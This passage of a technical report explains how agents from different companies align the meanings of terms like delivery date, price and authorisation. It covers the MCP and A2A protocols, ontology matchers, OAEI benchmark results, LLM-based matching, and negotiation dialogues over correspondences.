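docs.rs' *Struct Tool*, a reference page for programmers, confirms that only the name and the input schema are compulsory. MCP and A2A therefore have opposite gaps. An MCP tool must have a schema for its inputs but can omit the description, while an A2A skill must have a description but cannot include a schema.

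If the supplier offers its ordering function as an MCP tool, the buyer's agent might see this:

```json
{
  "name": "place_order",
  "description": "Places an authorised order for pumps.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_reference": { "type": "string" },
      "item": { "enum": ["P-20 pump", "P-20 pump set"] },
      "quantity": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
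      "delivery_date": { "type": "string", "format": "date" },
      "price_per_item": { "type": "number" },
      "currency": { "enum": ["EUR"] },
      "authorised": { "type": "boolean" }
    },
    "required": ["customer_reference", "item", "quantity",
      "delivery_date", "price_per_item", "currency", "authorised"]
  }
}
```

The schema helps with two of the differences in the pump order. The buyer's model can probably match its order number to `customer_reference`. The schema also reveals the difference between pumps and pump sets, because the buyer's agent has to choose one of the two items. It can't tell which from its own records, so it has a reason to ask its principal.

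The other three differences remain, because the date, the price and the value `true` are valid under either side's reading. The supplier could settle each with a short note in the schema, such as "the day the goods leave our warehouse". Neither protocol requires such notes, though, and a developer has to notice the difference before writing one.

### Links to published vocabularies

Another group of designs attaches terms to definitions that already exist. They use JSON-LD, a form of JSON in which a block called `@context` links field names to terms in a published vocabulary. The buyer's agent could label its date with a schema.org term for the latest day a parcel may arrive:

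```json
{
  "@context": {
    "schema": "<address of the schema.org vocabulary>",
    "delivery_date": "schema:expectedArrivalUntil"
  },
  "delivery_date": "2027-03-05"
}
```

A supplier's program can use the label to determine, without a language model, that the date refers to arrival, even though the program's own `delivery_date` refers to dispatch.

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) applies this idea to unfamiliar agents on the open Web. Each agent publishes a JSON-LD description and has a decentralised identifier, which lets it prove its identity with a cryptographic key instead of an account on a central service. An index can collect the descriptions by visiting websites, or agents can submit their own. Yuan and colleagues note that ANP leaves the harder work of reconciling specialised vocabularies to others.

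The Eclipse Foundation's LMOS (Language Model Operating System) also uses JSON-LD and signs each description. It borrows a model from W3C's standards for connected devices, in which everything an agent offers is a property to read, an action to request or an event to follow. The supplier's stock level would be a property, placing an order would be an action, and the departure of the goods would be an event. A buyer that sees a separate event for departure is more likely to notice that the departure date is not the arrival date.

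These links work only if somebody chooses them correctly. A developer could link the supplier's dispatch date to the arrival term because the names look alike, and the program would then have a precise but false definition. If the companies use different vocabularies, the program can detect that the terms have different identifiers but not how they are related. A general vocabulary may also have no term for a distinction that matters, as with schema.org and the manager's signature.

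The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), from the standards body Ecma International, relies on natural language instead. A supplier can explain its delivery terms in a sentence without looking for a matching term in anyone's vocabulary. But it can also write "delivery on 5 March" without any explanation, which leaves a program with no label to check.

### How 18 protocols compare

The survey by Yuan and colleagues, from April 2026, puts these designs on one scale. It divides each of its three layers into three features. The communication layer covers transport, streaming and security. The syntactic layer, which concerns format, covers schemas, the life cycle of a task and the reporting of errors. The semantic layer covers clarification, shared context and verification. The researchers judged whether each protocol's specification supports a feature explicitly, partly or hardly at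 all. Here are some of their verdicts:

| Protocol | Transport | Schemas | Clarification | Shared context | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| A2A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| ANP | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agora | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PXP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the 18 protocols support transport and format much better than meaning, and the researchers name only A2A, Agora and PXP as examples of relatively explicit semantic support. Agora lets agents negotiate a format in plain language and save it for later use. PXP was designed for a person and a language model analysing data together, so it is of little help to two companies' agents. The researchers rated LMOS "partly" for clarification and "yes" for shared context.

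The overall pattern is convincing because anyone can check the specifications for these features. Some individual scores are weaker evidence. A2A's "yes" for clarification fits the `INPUT_REQUIRED` state, but that state only lets an agent ask once it has noticed a problem. The checks that the survey describes for ANP mostly establish who published a description, not whether the reader understood it as intended. The sample is also mixed, and includes a theoretical model of robots that work out their positions.

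Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) classified nine protocols in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*. Only two let agents negotiate a schema while they are running. In most, agents agree on their formats in advance or choose from a fixed set. Few let agents find each other without a central service.

### Whether meaning belongs in the protocol

Yuan and colleagues want protocols to include ways to clarify and verify meaning. Otherwise, they argue, every developer has to add them separately through prompts and custom code, and the results are incompatible. They call this accumulated burden "semantic debt".

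The opposing view is that a protocol should deliver messages and leave their meaning to applications and models. According to the survey, MCP's designers left meaning out to keep the protocol simple and widely compatible. The history of KQML, FIPA-ACL and OWL-S supports their choice, since these designs dealt with meaning more formally and never spread widely. Language models have also made the omission less of a problem. Sander and colleagues note that an agent can learn to use a new tool just from a description in its prompt.

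Adoption is the strongest evidence for this side. The current MCP specification, the fifth release, is dated 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's software kits are downloaded over 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year. These figures show that developers value a simple protocol, but they don't measure whether agents understand each other through it. Yuan and colleagues recommend MCP mainly where one organisation controls both ends of the connection. In that case, a manager can decide what "delivery date" means.

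A2A reached its stable version 1.0 in March 2026 and joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) states that more than 150 organisations back it and that it runs in production in supply chains and financial services. But public cards are still rare. Lane's *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (2026) checked the hosts in a large catalogue of companies with programming interfaces. Among the 20,185 hosts that answered, it found cards from only 65 providers, 15 of which kept theirs at an old path where current clients don't look.

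Lane also reports that only 10 of the 65 cards are fully valid, but that figure is doubtful because the check counted `supportedInterfaces` as an error, although version 1.0 requires it. The count of 65 is more reliable, but it leaves out agents that companies connect privately. Some of the cards point to MCP servers instead of A2A agents, so their publishers apparently wanted a standard way to describe a service more than they wanted A2A itself.

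Neither side has measured how often agents from different companies misunderstand each other. The survey shows that specifications lack certain features, but its examples of the resulting failures are only illustrative. Ben Khaled and Monticolo's maintenance experiment comes closer to testing this, but all its agents used the same graph.

The two positions are easier to combine for the pump order than the argument suggests. No general protocol can define "delivery date" for every trade, but it can let agents state which definition applies. A2A already does this through extensions. A card can list extensions, each with a unique identifier, and mark any of them as required, which means clients must understand and comply with it. A pump trade association could publish an extension under which the delivery date is the day of arrival, prices exclude freight and tax, and "authorised" means that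 a manager has signed. This resembles the ontology field in a FIPA message, except that the supplier can make it a condition of doing business. Somebody still has to write the definitions, and the buyer's developer has to implement them correctly.

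## Matching two vocabularies

A note in a schema or a link to a published vocabulary settles what a term means only if a developer has written one. Otherwise, somebody has to work out which of the supplier's terms correspond to which of the buyer's. A person can match five terms on each side in minutes, but industrial catalogues have thousands of classes, so researchers have built programs, called matchers, that read two ontologies and propose an alignment.

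### How a matcher reaches its proposals

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), a paper on comparing formal versions of laws, lists the evidence that matchers use: the names of the terms, their place in the hierarchy, the instances recorded under them, and the axioms from which a program called a reasoner can derive logical consequences.

This example uses five terms from each side of the pump order. The buyer has Pump, orderNumber, deliveryDate, pricePerItem and costCentre, a code for the department that pays. The supplier has PumpSet, customerReference, deliveryDate, arrivalDate and netPrice. The supplier's deliveryDate is still the day of dispatch. The supplier records the day the lorry reaches the customer as arrivalDate, so the buyer's deliveryDate matches the supplier's arrivalDate. The example also assumes that staff at the two companies handled ten small orders by email last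 year, before either company had an agent, and that both companies kept records.

A simple matcher could score each of the 25 possible pairs in three ways. The name score is the number of words the two names share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two names. The structure score gives half a point if both terms describe the same kind of thing and another half if both hold the same kind of value. Pump and PumpSet get the full point because both are concepts directly under Product. The instance score is the share of the ten past orders on which the two records agree.

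| Buyer's term | Supplier's term | Name | Structure | Instances | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | PumpSet | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| orderNumber | customerReference | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| deliveryDate | deliveryDate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| deliveryDate | arrivalDate | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| pricePerItem | netPrice | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| costCentre | customerReference | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

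The other 19 pairs score 0.17 or less. The matcher drops every pair below a threshold, say 0.5, and then keeps only the best partner for each term, which leaves three pairs. The first pair needs a different relation, because the records show that Pump is broader than PumpSet. Every pump set the supplier sold appears under Pump in the buyer's records, but four of the ten pump orders were for bare pumps. The second pair is right, although the names have no word in common. The third is wrong. Its two dates disagreed in all ten orders, but it still scored higher than the correct pair because its names and structure match perfectly.

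A designer who already knows the correct match can fix this by counting the instance score twice, which puts arrivalDate ahead by 0.66 to 0.50. But two companies with no shared history have no instance score, so the wrong pair gets a perfect 1.00.

The reasoner doesn't help either, because neither ontology in the pump order specifies where the goods are on the delivery date. If the buyer's ontology placed them at the buyer's site and the supplier's placed them in the supplier's warehouse, a reasoner could reject the match, because goods cannot be in two places at once.

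Some matchers combine ranks instead of scores. In *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*, Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2025) say their matcher, Agent-OM, does this because an average cannot separate candidates that tie and lowers the score of a term whose description is missing. Combining ranks would still mismatch the delivery date, since the wrong candidate comes first on two of the three lists. Ranks also have no statistical link to confidence, so Agent-OM reports only that each correspondence reached 0.90.

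The price pair failed because the buyer's figure includes freight and tax. Relating the two prices takes a formula, which matching researchers call a complex correspondence, and few programs look for those.

### Precision, recall and F-score

To score a matcher, researchers compare its output with a reference alignment, usually one that experts have compiled or checked. Precision is the share of returned correspondences that are correct, and recall is the share of true correspondences that the matcher found. Suppose the reference contains 100 correspondences and the matcher returns 90, of which 81 are correct:

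```
precision = correct / returned = 81 / 90  = 0.90
recall    = correct / true     = 81 / 100 = 0.81
F-score   = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
          = 2 × 0.90 × 0.81 / (0.90 + 0.81) ≈ 0.85
```

The F-score is an average of precision and recall that stays near the lower of the two. A matcher that returned a single correct correspondence would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.01, but an F-score of 0.02.

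The F-score weights missing and false correspondences equally, but an agent that places orders should not. The agent can notice a missing correspondence and ask about it, but a false one gives it no reason to stop.

Filtering can affect the result more than the scoring formula. In *Open Ontologies* (2026), restricting each term to one match raised the F-score on a standard anatomy task from 0.182 to 0.832, while changing the signal weights moved it by less than 0.004. The developers warn that the structural signals were mostly zero on this task, so weights may matter more elsewhere. The one-match rule also causes a problem in the pump order, where Pump is broader than both of the supplier's kinds of pump but could be matched with only one.

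Errors add up when a message uses several terms. If a request uses four matched terms, each with a 0.9 probability of being right, the whole request is right with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, provided the errors are independent. They may not be, since a matcher that worked from an outdated copy of the supplier's ontology could get several terms wrong at once. If all four terms were always right or wrong together, 90 per cent of requests would be right and the rest would have all four terms wrong. If no two errors ever fell in the same request, only 60 per cent of requests would be right.

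### Language models as matchers

A language model can judge whether two terms mean the same thing, but judging every pair is impractical. The anatomy task has 2,744 classes for mice and 3,304 for humans, which makes about nine million pairs. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues, 2025) lists prices and request limits for several models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, nine million yes-or-no questions would cost only $160 to $300, but would take about two and a half years at the listed limit of 10,000 requests a day.

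Most systems therefore retrieve a few candidates first and let the model judge only those. *AgentMap* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. The program turns each term's label and synonyms into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and picks the five nearest terms in the other ontology. It then asks the model whether any of the five is equivalent. If one is, the program makes a second call to compare that term with its closest parent and child, in case one of them fits better. If none is, the program searches up the hierarchy for the narrowest term that is still broader than the original. Given the supplier's PumpSet, it should find no equivalent on the buyer's side and return Pump.

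Matching a term to a broader one is much harder than matching it to an equivalent. With GPT-4.1-mini, the system got 94 to 98 per cent of the equivalences right on three pairs of medical ontologies and 75 per cent on a pair of food ontologies. When the right answer was a broader term, it succeeded in only 17 to 51 per cent of cases. Part of the gap may come from the test, because the researchers created these cases by deleting the equivalent term and then accepted only its direct parent as correct. Any other defensible broader term counted as an error.

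A short list of candidates seems to be about the right amount to show the model. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* cites earlier work in which choosing among several candidates worked better than judging isolated pairs or every combination at once. Giving the model the whole file did not help in a separate test in *Open Ontologies*, where its F-score was 0.323 when it read the raw ontology, 0.431 with no file, and 0.717 with tools for querying the ontology.

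Lushnei and colleagues use the model more sparingly. They start from LogMap, a matcher that combines names, structure and logical reasoning, and send the model only LogMap's uncertain pairs. For each pair, they give the model the two names, a parent category for each and any synonyms, and ask for "True" or "False". Over nine biomedical tasks, the best combination of model and prompt accepted 82 per cent of the true pairs and rejected 73 per cent of the false ones. Average precision rose from 0.811 to 0.851, recall fell from 0.691 to 0.683, and the F-score rose from 0.737 to 0.749. A simulated expert who errs a fifth of the time gives roughly the same benefit. On one of the nine tasks, the model accepted fewer than half of the true pairs, and LogMap would have done better without it.

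All the experiments cost less than $50. The researchers also checked whether the models had memorised the published answers. The model they tested did no better than chance when given only the terms' identifiers, without names, which makes wholesale memorisation unlikely.

This selectiveness is a drawback for the pump order, because the pairs that LogMap refers to the model typically have different labels or contexts. Two terms that are both called deliveryDate and both belong to an order look like a safe match, so LogMap would probably never refer them to the model.

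### Results from 2025 and 2026

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared matchers on common tasks since 2004. Its 2025 campaign had 12 tracks and 20 participating systems. These are some of the results that Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues (2025) report in *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*, with precision and recall for the disease task from Jiménez-Ruiz, Lushnei and colleagues (2025), *LogMap Family welcomes LogMapLLM in the OAEI 2025*:

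| Task | System | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and human anatomy | Matcha | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.941 |
| | Agent-OM (GPT-4o) | 0.959 | 0.883 | 0.920 |
| | LogMapLLM (Gemini 2.5) | 0.964 | 0.842 | 0.899 |
| | LogMap | 0.917 | 0.848 | 0.881 |
| | Identical labels only | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.766 |
| Two disease ontologies | LogMapBio | 0.860 | 0.962 | 0.908 |
| | LogMapLLM (Gemini 2.5) | 0.932 | 0.883 | 0.907 |
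| | LogMap | 0.843 | 0.893 | 0.867 |
| Conference organisation | ALIN | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| | LogMap | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| | Agent-OM (GPT-4o) | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Circular economy | LogMap | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| | Agent-OM (GPT-4o) | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

Specialised matchers led all four tasks, though only narrowly on diseases. Some are also much faster. On anatomy, LogMap took 8 seconds and Matcha 47, while LogMapLLM took about 500. But ALIN took 1,004 seconds and LogMapBio 1,750, so matchers without a language model are not always faster. Cost also affects quality. Qiang and colleagues used GPT-4o only for small tasks and a free model, Llama 3 8B, for the large biomedical ones, where Agent-OM's F-scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.75, compared with 0.59 to 0.87 for LogMap.

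LogMapBio, which came first overall in the biomedical track, does not use a language model. It finds other ontologies in a public library and uses them as intermediaries between the two being matched, much like the hubs described earlier. Good reference material on a subject can evidently help with matching as much as a general model's knowledge of language.

Language models help most when the wording differs. Agent-OM had the best average F-score on archaeological vocabularies in several languages, though only 0.33, and was the first system to find any correspondences between French and Italian. *When Do LLMs Actually Help* (2026) found the same strength in a task that involved judging whether the two product records in each of 2,194 pairs described the same product. The language model was right on 2,086 pairs and a rule-based program on 2,089, but they failed on different ones. The model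 did better with abbreviated or reworded descriptions, while the rules did better when two records shared an exact model number but described the product differently, because the language model gave the number too little weight. Adding examples and guidance on product codes to the prompt made the language model worse, lowering its recall from 0.902 to 0.846. At least one of the two methods was right on 98 per cent of the pairs, so a purchasing agent should use ordinary code to compare model numbers and a language model to compare descriptions.

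The worst results are the ones closest to the pump order. A new track used product classification standards such as eClass, ETIM and UNSPSC, which companies use to sort goods in catalogues. No matcher's average F-score across the five pairs of standards reached 10 per cent, though scores varied widely between pairs. For ETIM and eClass, where most of the reference correspondences are equivalences, the best system reached 44 per cent. For eClass and UNSPSC, where the reference has 329 equivalences and more than 55,000 pairs that only overlap, no system reached even 1 per cent. A more lenient measure, which gives credit for partly correct relations, raised the best average only to about 13 per cent. Neither Agent-OM nor LogMapLLM entered this track, so its results are not evidence against language models, but Song and colleagues' results for broader terms give little reason to expect that language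 models would do well easily.

Complex correspondences, the kind that the price needs, fared no better. On the conference ontologies the single entrant found no correct ones.

According to the organisers, the established matching techniques have plateaued. The language models in these tests are well behind those of late 2026, so models may now do a larger share of the matching.

### When an alignment breaks the logic

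An alignment can look sensible line by line and still produce nonsense once a program treats it as logic. Suppose the buyer's ontology states that Pump and SparePart are disjoint, which means that nothing can be both. The supplier has a single concept, Item, for everything it sells, and a matcher declares both of the buyer's concepts equivalent to it:

```
Pump and SparePart are disjoint     (buyer's ontology)
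Pump      ≡ Item                    (alignment)
SparePart ≡ Item                    (alignment)
therefore  Pump ≡ SparePart
therefore  nothing can be a Pump
```

The buyer's ontology also contains pumpP20, which is a Pump, so the merged ontology is contradictory. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, including both that order 4471 is authorised and that it is not.

OAEI (2025) defines two principles that researchers use to test alignments. Under the consistency principle, an alignment should not leave any class in the merged ontology unsatisfiable, that is, unable to have members. Under the conservativity principle, it should not create new relations between concepts of the same original ontology. If a matcher declares both PumpSet and BarePump equivalent to the buyer's Pump, and the two classes are not declared disjoint, the alignment creates no contradiction.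 But it implies that every bare pump is a pump set, which is false and which the supplier never stated. Not every conservativity violation is an error, because the new relation may be true and merely missing from the original ontology.

Repair means removing or weakening a correspondence. If the buyer deletes the link between SparePart and Item, the contradiction disappears, but the remaining equivalence classifies every gasket the supplier sells as a pump. Weakening is better here, because Pump and SparePart can each be narrower than Item without conflict. The buyer's agent then cannot determine from the word "item" which kind it is getting, which accurately reflects the information it has. Agents can also make such repairs during a dialogue, as *Limiting logical violations in ontology alignment through negotiation* (2016) describes.

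*Consistency Is Not Coherence* (Rovai, 2026) shows that one correspondence can leave many classes unable to have members. Rovai aligned two British data standards, IES for defence and security and HQDM for infrastructure, starting from a list of correspondences compiled by hand. Treating 13 of them as equivalences gave a merged ontology that passed the usual check for contradictions, because its statements could all be true together if some classes were empty. But 100 classes that had been usable before, including Witness and Customer, could no longer have any members. The merge also created 218 new relations within the original standards. Rovai traces the 100 empty classes to a single correspondence, whose target in HQDM could not have any members even before the alignment.

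Rovai's repair method first tries each correspondence as "narrower than", moves up to a broader target if that causes a violation, and then tests whether the reverse direction also holds. It introduced no new violations, kept eight full equivalences and took about two minutes on a laptop.

The same study has an example similar to the delivery date. Both standards have the term "event", but an IES event lasts for some time and has participants, while an HQDM event is an instant. LogMap wrongly matched the two, and so did both language models that Rovai tried, which answered only 6 and 7 of 12 questions correctly. Rovai's method avoided the mistake, but the handmade list it used already paired the IES event with HQDM's "activity". A reasoner can detect when a correspondence conflicts with what the ontologies state, but it cannot find a meaning that neither of them states.

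Matchers differ widely in how thoroughly they check their alignments for logical consistency, which the F-score doesn't measure. On the conference task, ALIN's F-score was 0.01 higher than LogMap's, but 7 of ALIN's 21 alignments produced unsatisfiable classes, while none of LogMap's did. For a new 2026 track on defence and intelligence ontologies, OAEI (2026) provides reference alignments in repaired and unrepaired versions and accepts "no candidate matches" as an answer to some questions.

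### What a good score leaves open about one order

An F-score averages over hundreds or thousands of terms, but an order for 200 pumps depends on about seven of them. If a matcher has a precision of 0.95, 5 per cent of its matches are wrong, and the delivery date may be one of them. The score counts every error equally, whether it concerns the colour of the casing or the authority to commit 80,000 euros.

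Scores also don't carry over from one subject to another. Matcha's score fell from 0.94 on anatomy to 0.60 on the circular economy, where all four systems made false matches between terms that only shared a word. Medical benchmarks may hide this weakness. Qiang and colleagues point out that different concepts rarely have the same name in some biomedical tasks, so a matcher can do well there without being tested on a pair like the two delivery dates.

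The confidence a system gives a correspondence is a poor guide to whether the correspondence is correct. Five of the seven systems in the conference track gave every correspondence a confidence of 1.0. In the circular-economy track, all the correspondences that Matcha gave its highest confidence were wrong.

Even a perfect score would only mean agreement with the reference alignment, which is also a human judgement. When OAEI's organisers had a group of people vote on the conference reference, some of its correspondences got almost no support. The reference also describes the ontologies as their authors wrote them, whereas the pump order depends on how this supplier's warehouse uses a term this year. Finding that out requires asking the supplier or testing the term on shared cases. For the pumps, it would be enough for one person to check the date, price and authorisation before the first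 order goes out.

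## Agreeing on meanings with an unfamiliar agent

Checking the date, price and authorisation terms before the first order requires knowing what both companies mean by them. An unfamiliar supplier may not want to reveal what it means, and even if it does, the two sides may not accept the same alignment. Different matchers produce different results, so each company can arrive with its own list of correspondences. A company whose ontology has detailed axioms can rely on logical evidence, while one whose ontology is little more than a list of terms has to rely on names. The companies' interests can also differ, since the supplier gains about four days if "delivery date" means the day of dispatch.

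Researchers working on symbolic agents therefore treated an alignment as something two agents must negotiate. In most of their designs, the agents start with candidate correspondences and exchange reasons or degrees of belief. A few studies examine what agents can do if they have no common language for discussing meaning.

### Arguments for and against a correspondence

Laera and colleagues consider an agent that wants a service from another agent whose ontology it does not know. Both can consult a repository where several matchers have stored candidate correspondences, together with their reasons for proposing them. The agents argue only about the terms that the request needs. An argument has three parts:

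x = ⟨G, m, σ⟩

Here m is the disputed correspondence, σ is a plus or minus sign that shows whether the argument is for or against it, and G is the ground, the evidence that the argument relies on. There are five kinds of ground:

| Ground | What it compares | Example from the pump order |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | What the definitions logically allow | Where the goods can be on the delivery date |
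| Internal structural | The terms' own properties, such as the values they take | Both terms hold a single date |
| External structural | The terms' relations to other terms | Pump and PumpSet both fall under Product |
| Terminological | The names | Both names contain the word "date" |
| Extensional | The known instances | The dates that both companies recorded for the same orders |

Each agent privately ranks these kinds of ground. Laera and colleagues suggest basing the ranking on the agent's own ontology, so that an agent whose ontology has many instances favours extensional grounds and one whose ontology has little structure favours names. Each agent also has a private confidence threshold and argues against any candidate whose confidence falls below it.

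Two arguments attack each other if they concern the same correspondence and have opposite signs. The researchers started from a theory of argument in which every attack succeeds, but in their version an attack by x on y succeeds unless the agent judging it ranks y's ground above x's.

Each agent then looks for a position it can defend, which is a set of arguments that meets two conditions. No argument in the set successfully attacks another, and for every outside argument that successfully attacks the set, some argument in the set successfully attacks it back. The set is a preferred extension if the agent cannot add more arguments without breaking these conditions.

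### A dispute about the delivery date

Suppose the buyer's and supplier's agents have to decide whether their two deliveryDate terms are equivalent. The ten small orders from last year provide one of the three arguments:

| | Argument | Ground | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The names are identical | Terminological | For |
| B | Both terms belong to an order | External structural | For |
| C | The dates differ in all ten past orders | Extensional | Against |

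The buyer's ontology includes its past orders, so its agent ranks instances first, then names, then external structure. For this agent, C defeats A and B, and their attacks on C fail, so its preferred extension is {C}. The supplier keeps past orders outside its ontology, so its agent ranks names first, then external structure, then instances. For that agent, the attacks by A and B succeed and C's attacks fail, so its preferred extension is {A, B}.

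The agents now exchange their preferred extensions. An "agreed" alignment contains only correspondences whose supporting arguments appear in every preferred extension of every agent. Neither A nor B meets this condition, so the agents correctly reject the equivalence.

They also have to consider the true correspondence, between the buyer's deliveryDate and the supplier's arrivalDate:

| | Argument | Ground | Sign |
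|---|---|---|---|
| D | Both names contain "date" | Terminological | For |
| E | One term belongs to an order and the other to a shipment | External structural | Against |
| F | The dates agree in nine of ten past orders | Extensional | For |

For the buyer's agent, D and F both defeat E. For the supplier's agent, E defeats F because this agent ranks structure above instances. But it ranks names above structure, so D defeats E and thereby defends F. Both agents reach the preferred extension {D, F} and accept the correspondence.

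This good outcome depends on small details. If the agents did not count the shared word "date" as a similarity, the supplier's agent would have no answer to E, and the agents would have no correspondence for the delivery date. It would be worse if the buyer's agent also ranked names first, because both agents would then accept A and B, and therefore the false equivalence. Companies that have never traded have no argument C, so their agents would accept the false equivalence under any ranking.

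An agent that ranks two kinds of ground equally can have several preferred extensions, because opposing arguments then defeat each other. For such cases, Laera and colleagues define an "agreeable" alignment, which adds correspondences supported in at least one preferred extension of every agent. They use both the agreed and agreeable alignments so that the agents can understand as many terms as possible. The agreed alignment is safer for terms that commit money.

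### How well the arguments worked

In the researchers' example, one agent uses Paper_Author and the other has both Author and Paper. The matchers gave the false match with Paper a confidence of 0.54 and the true match with Author only 0.45. The agent that gave priority to names accepted both matches. The other agent gave priority to external structure and objected to Paper because no broader or neighbouring concepts matched, so the agents dropped the false match despite its higher confidence. But they also accepted Research_Topic as equivalent to two different terms in the other ontology, since neither agent had an argument against either match.

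Laera and colleagues tested the method on 20 pairs of ontologies about bibliographic references. One agent always had the same reference ontology. The other had a copy of it, a version with features such as names or hierarchy removed, an ontology on an unrelated subject, or one of four ontologies from the Web. In most tests, argumentation produced a higher F-score than accepting every candidate in the repository would have. The results were mostly similar to those of three leading matchers of the time. On the four Web ontologies, argumentation did better than one of these matchers and about as well as another.

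In two tests, the agents ranked the grounds in opposite orders, one trusting names most and the other external structure. They could not agree on many of the correspondences, and the F-score fell to zero. Opposed rankings do not always prevent agreement, since a third test had the same rankings and the researchers do not list it as a failure. In two more tests, random strings had replaced the concept names. The repository then contained few candidates, so the agents had little to argue about.

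These tests measured accuracy when two agents followed the procedure sincerely. The agents had no conflicting commercial interests, although a main reason for the design was to let agents express private preferences.

### Keeping the ontologies private

The procedure also does little to protect confidentiality. The requesting agent sends only the terms it needs, but it first asks the other agent for its ontology. In the pump order, the supplier would reveal its whole model of products, prices and customers in exchange for a handful of the buyer's terms.

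In *Negotiating over Ontological Correspondences with Asymmetric and Incomplete Knowledge*, Payne and Tamma assume that agents keep their ontologies private, because the contents may be commercially sensitive and a rival that learns them in one transaction could exploit them in the next. Each agent has a private, incomplete list of correspondences between ontologies, drawn from past encounters or public matchers, and the two agents' lists can differ. An agent assigns each correspondence on its list a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The agents negotiate over these correspondences in an exchange called the Correspondence Inclusion Dialogue.

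The agents judge a correspondence by their joint belief, which is the average of their two degrees of belief. If one agent has never encountered the correspondence, that agent's belief counts as 0. Both agents ignore any correspondence whose joint belief is below an agreed threshold. The dialogue considers only equivalences, and the final alignment can match each term at most once.

Suppose the threshold is 0.45 and the agents hold these beliefs about the buyer's deliveryDate:

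| Supplier's term | Buyer's belief | Supplier's belief | Joint belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| deliveryDate | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| arrivalDate | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The exchange could run as follows:

1. The buyer's agent asserts the correspondence between the two deliveryDate terms, with a belief of 0.90. An agent always asserts its strongest undisclosed belief first.
2. The supplier's agent calculates a joint belief of 0.60. It also knows the alternative, arrivalDate. The buyer's belief in that can be at most 0.90, so the joint belief could be as high as 0.85. The supplier's agent therefore objects, and discloses its beliefs of 0.30 and 0.80.
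3. The buyer's agent calculates 0.65 for arrivalDate, which is above the threshold. It accepts this as a viable candidate and discloses its belief of 0.50.
4. Neither agent has another objection, so both end the round. The supplier's agent may then assert a correspondence of its own.

After the last round, both agents hold the same record of candidates and objections. They resolve it in descending order of joint belief, and each surviving correspondence removes the weaker ones that conflict with it. Here, arrivalDate removes deliveryDate. If the buyer's belief in arrivalDate had been 0.30 instead of 0.50, the joint belief would have been 0.55 and the agents would have accepted the false correspondence, deliveryDate.

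The order of the assertions limits how much the agents reveal. If the buyer's agent has just asserted a belief of 0.30 and the supplier's strongest undisclosed belief is 0.40, the joint belief cannot exceed 0.35, so the supplier's agent can withhold that correspondence.

### What the 95 per cent figure measures

Payne and Tamma report that the dialogue typically finds solutions with 95 per cent of the value of the optimum a central program would find with complete information. Their experiment used seven ontologies about organising conferences, which form 21 pairs. For each pair, they had alignments from 17 matchers. They divided 16 of these randomly and equally between two agents, and set each agent's belief in a correspondence to the share of that agent's alignments that contained the correspondence. They repeated each experiment 500 times.

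A program found the optimum by scoring every alignment that matches each term at most once. The score was the average belief in the alignment's correspondences. With the threshold at 2/16, the dialogue's alignment reached at least about 95 per cent of the best score for all but three of the 21 pairs. This is good evidence that the agents lose little by keeping part of their lists private.

The 95 per cent figure is not evidence that 95 per cent of the correspondences are correct, because the central program maximises the same beliefs that the agents have and so reproduces their mistakes. If all the matchers propose the false match between the two deliveryDate terms, both agents believe it with a degree of 1, and the optimum includes it.

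Payne and Tamma measured correctness separately, against reference alignments written by experts. These are the averages over the 21 pairs:

| Source of the alignment | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An average matcher | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Dialogue, threshold 1/16 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Dialogue, threshold 3/16 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Dialogue, threshold 14/16 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

At the lowest threshold, a correspondence needed to appear in only one of the 16 alignments to enter the dialogue, and most of those that survived were wrong. The highest threshold in the table suits an agent that places orders, for which precision matters more than recall, but about one correspondence in eleven was still wrong. The researchers also compare the dialogue with an average matcher and do not show that it beats the best of the 17.

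The often quoted 40 per cent improvement in precision is the best result for any pair at a threshold of 5/16. For another pair, precision fell by 5.5 per cent at the same threshold.

Higher thresholds also kept more information confidential. The agents disclosed 89.2 per cent of the distinct correspondences at 1/16, 22.3 per cent at 3/16 and 8.9 per cent at 7/16. Each disclosure reveals the names of two terms and a number, but nothing about the hierarchy or axioms around the terms. A competitor could still collect many of a supplier's terms by starting a new dialogue every week and asking about different parts of the catalogue. The experiment did not test this because each pair of agents met only once.

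### Finding new correspondences by asking for evidence

The dialogue only selects from correspondences that at least one agent already has. *Dialogues for finding Correspondences between partially disclosed Ontologies* (Payne and Tamma, 2016) contrasts it with a design for agents that have no correspondences. *Discovering Ontological Correspondences through Dialogue* (Santos, Payne and colleagues) describes that design in full. Each agent decides which of its terms it is willing to discuss and reveals facts about them one at a time.

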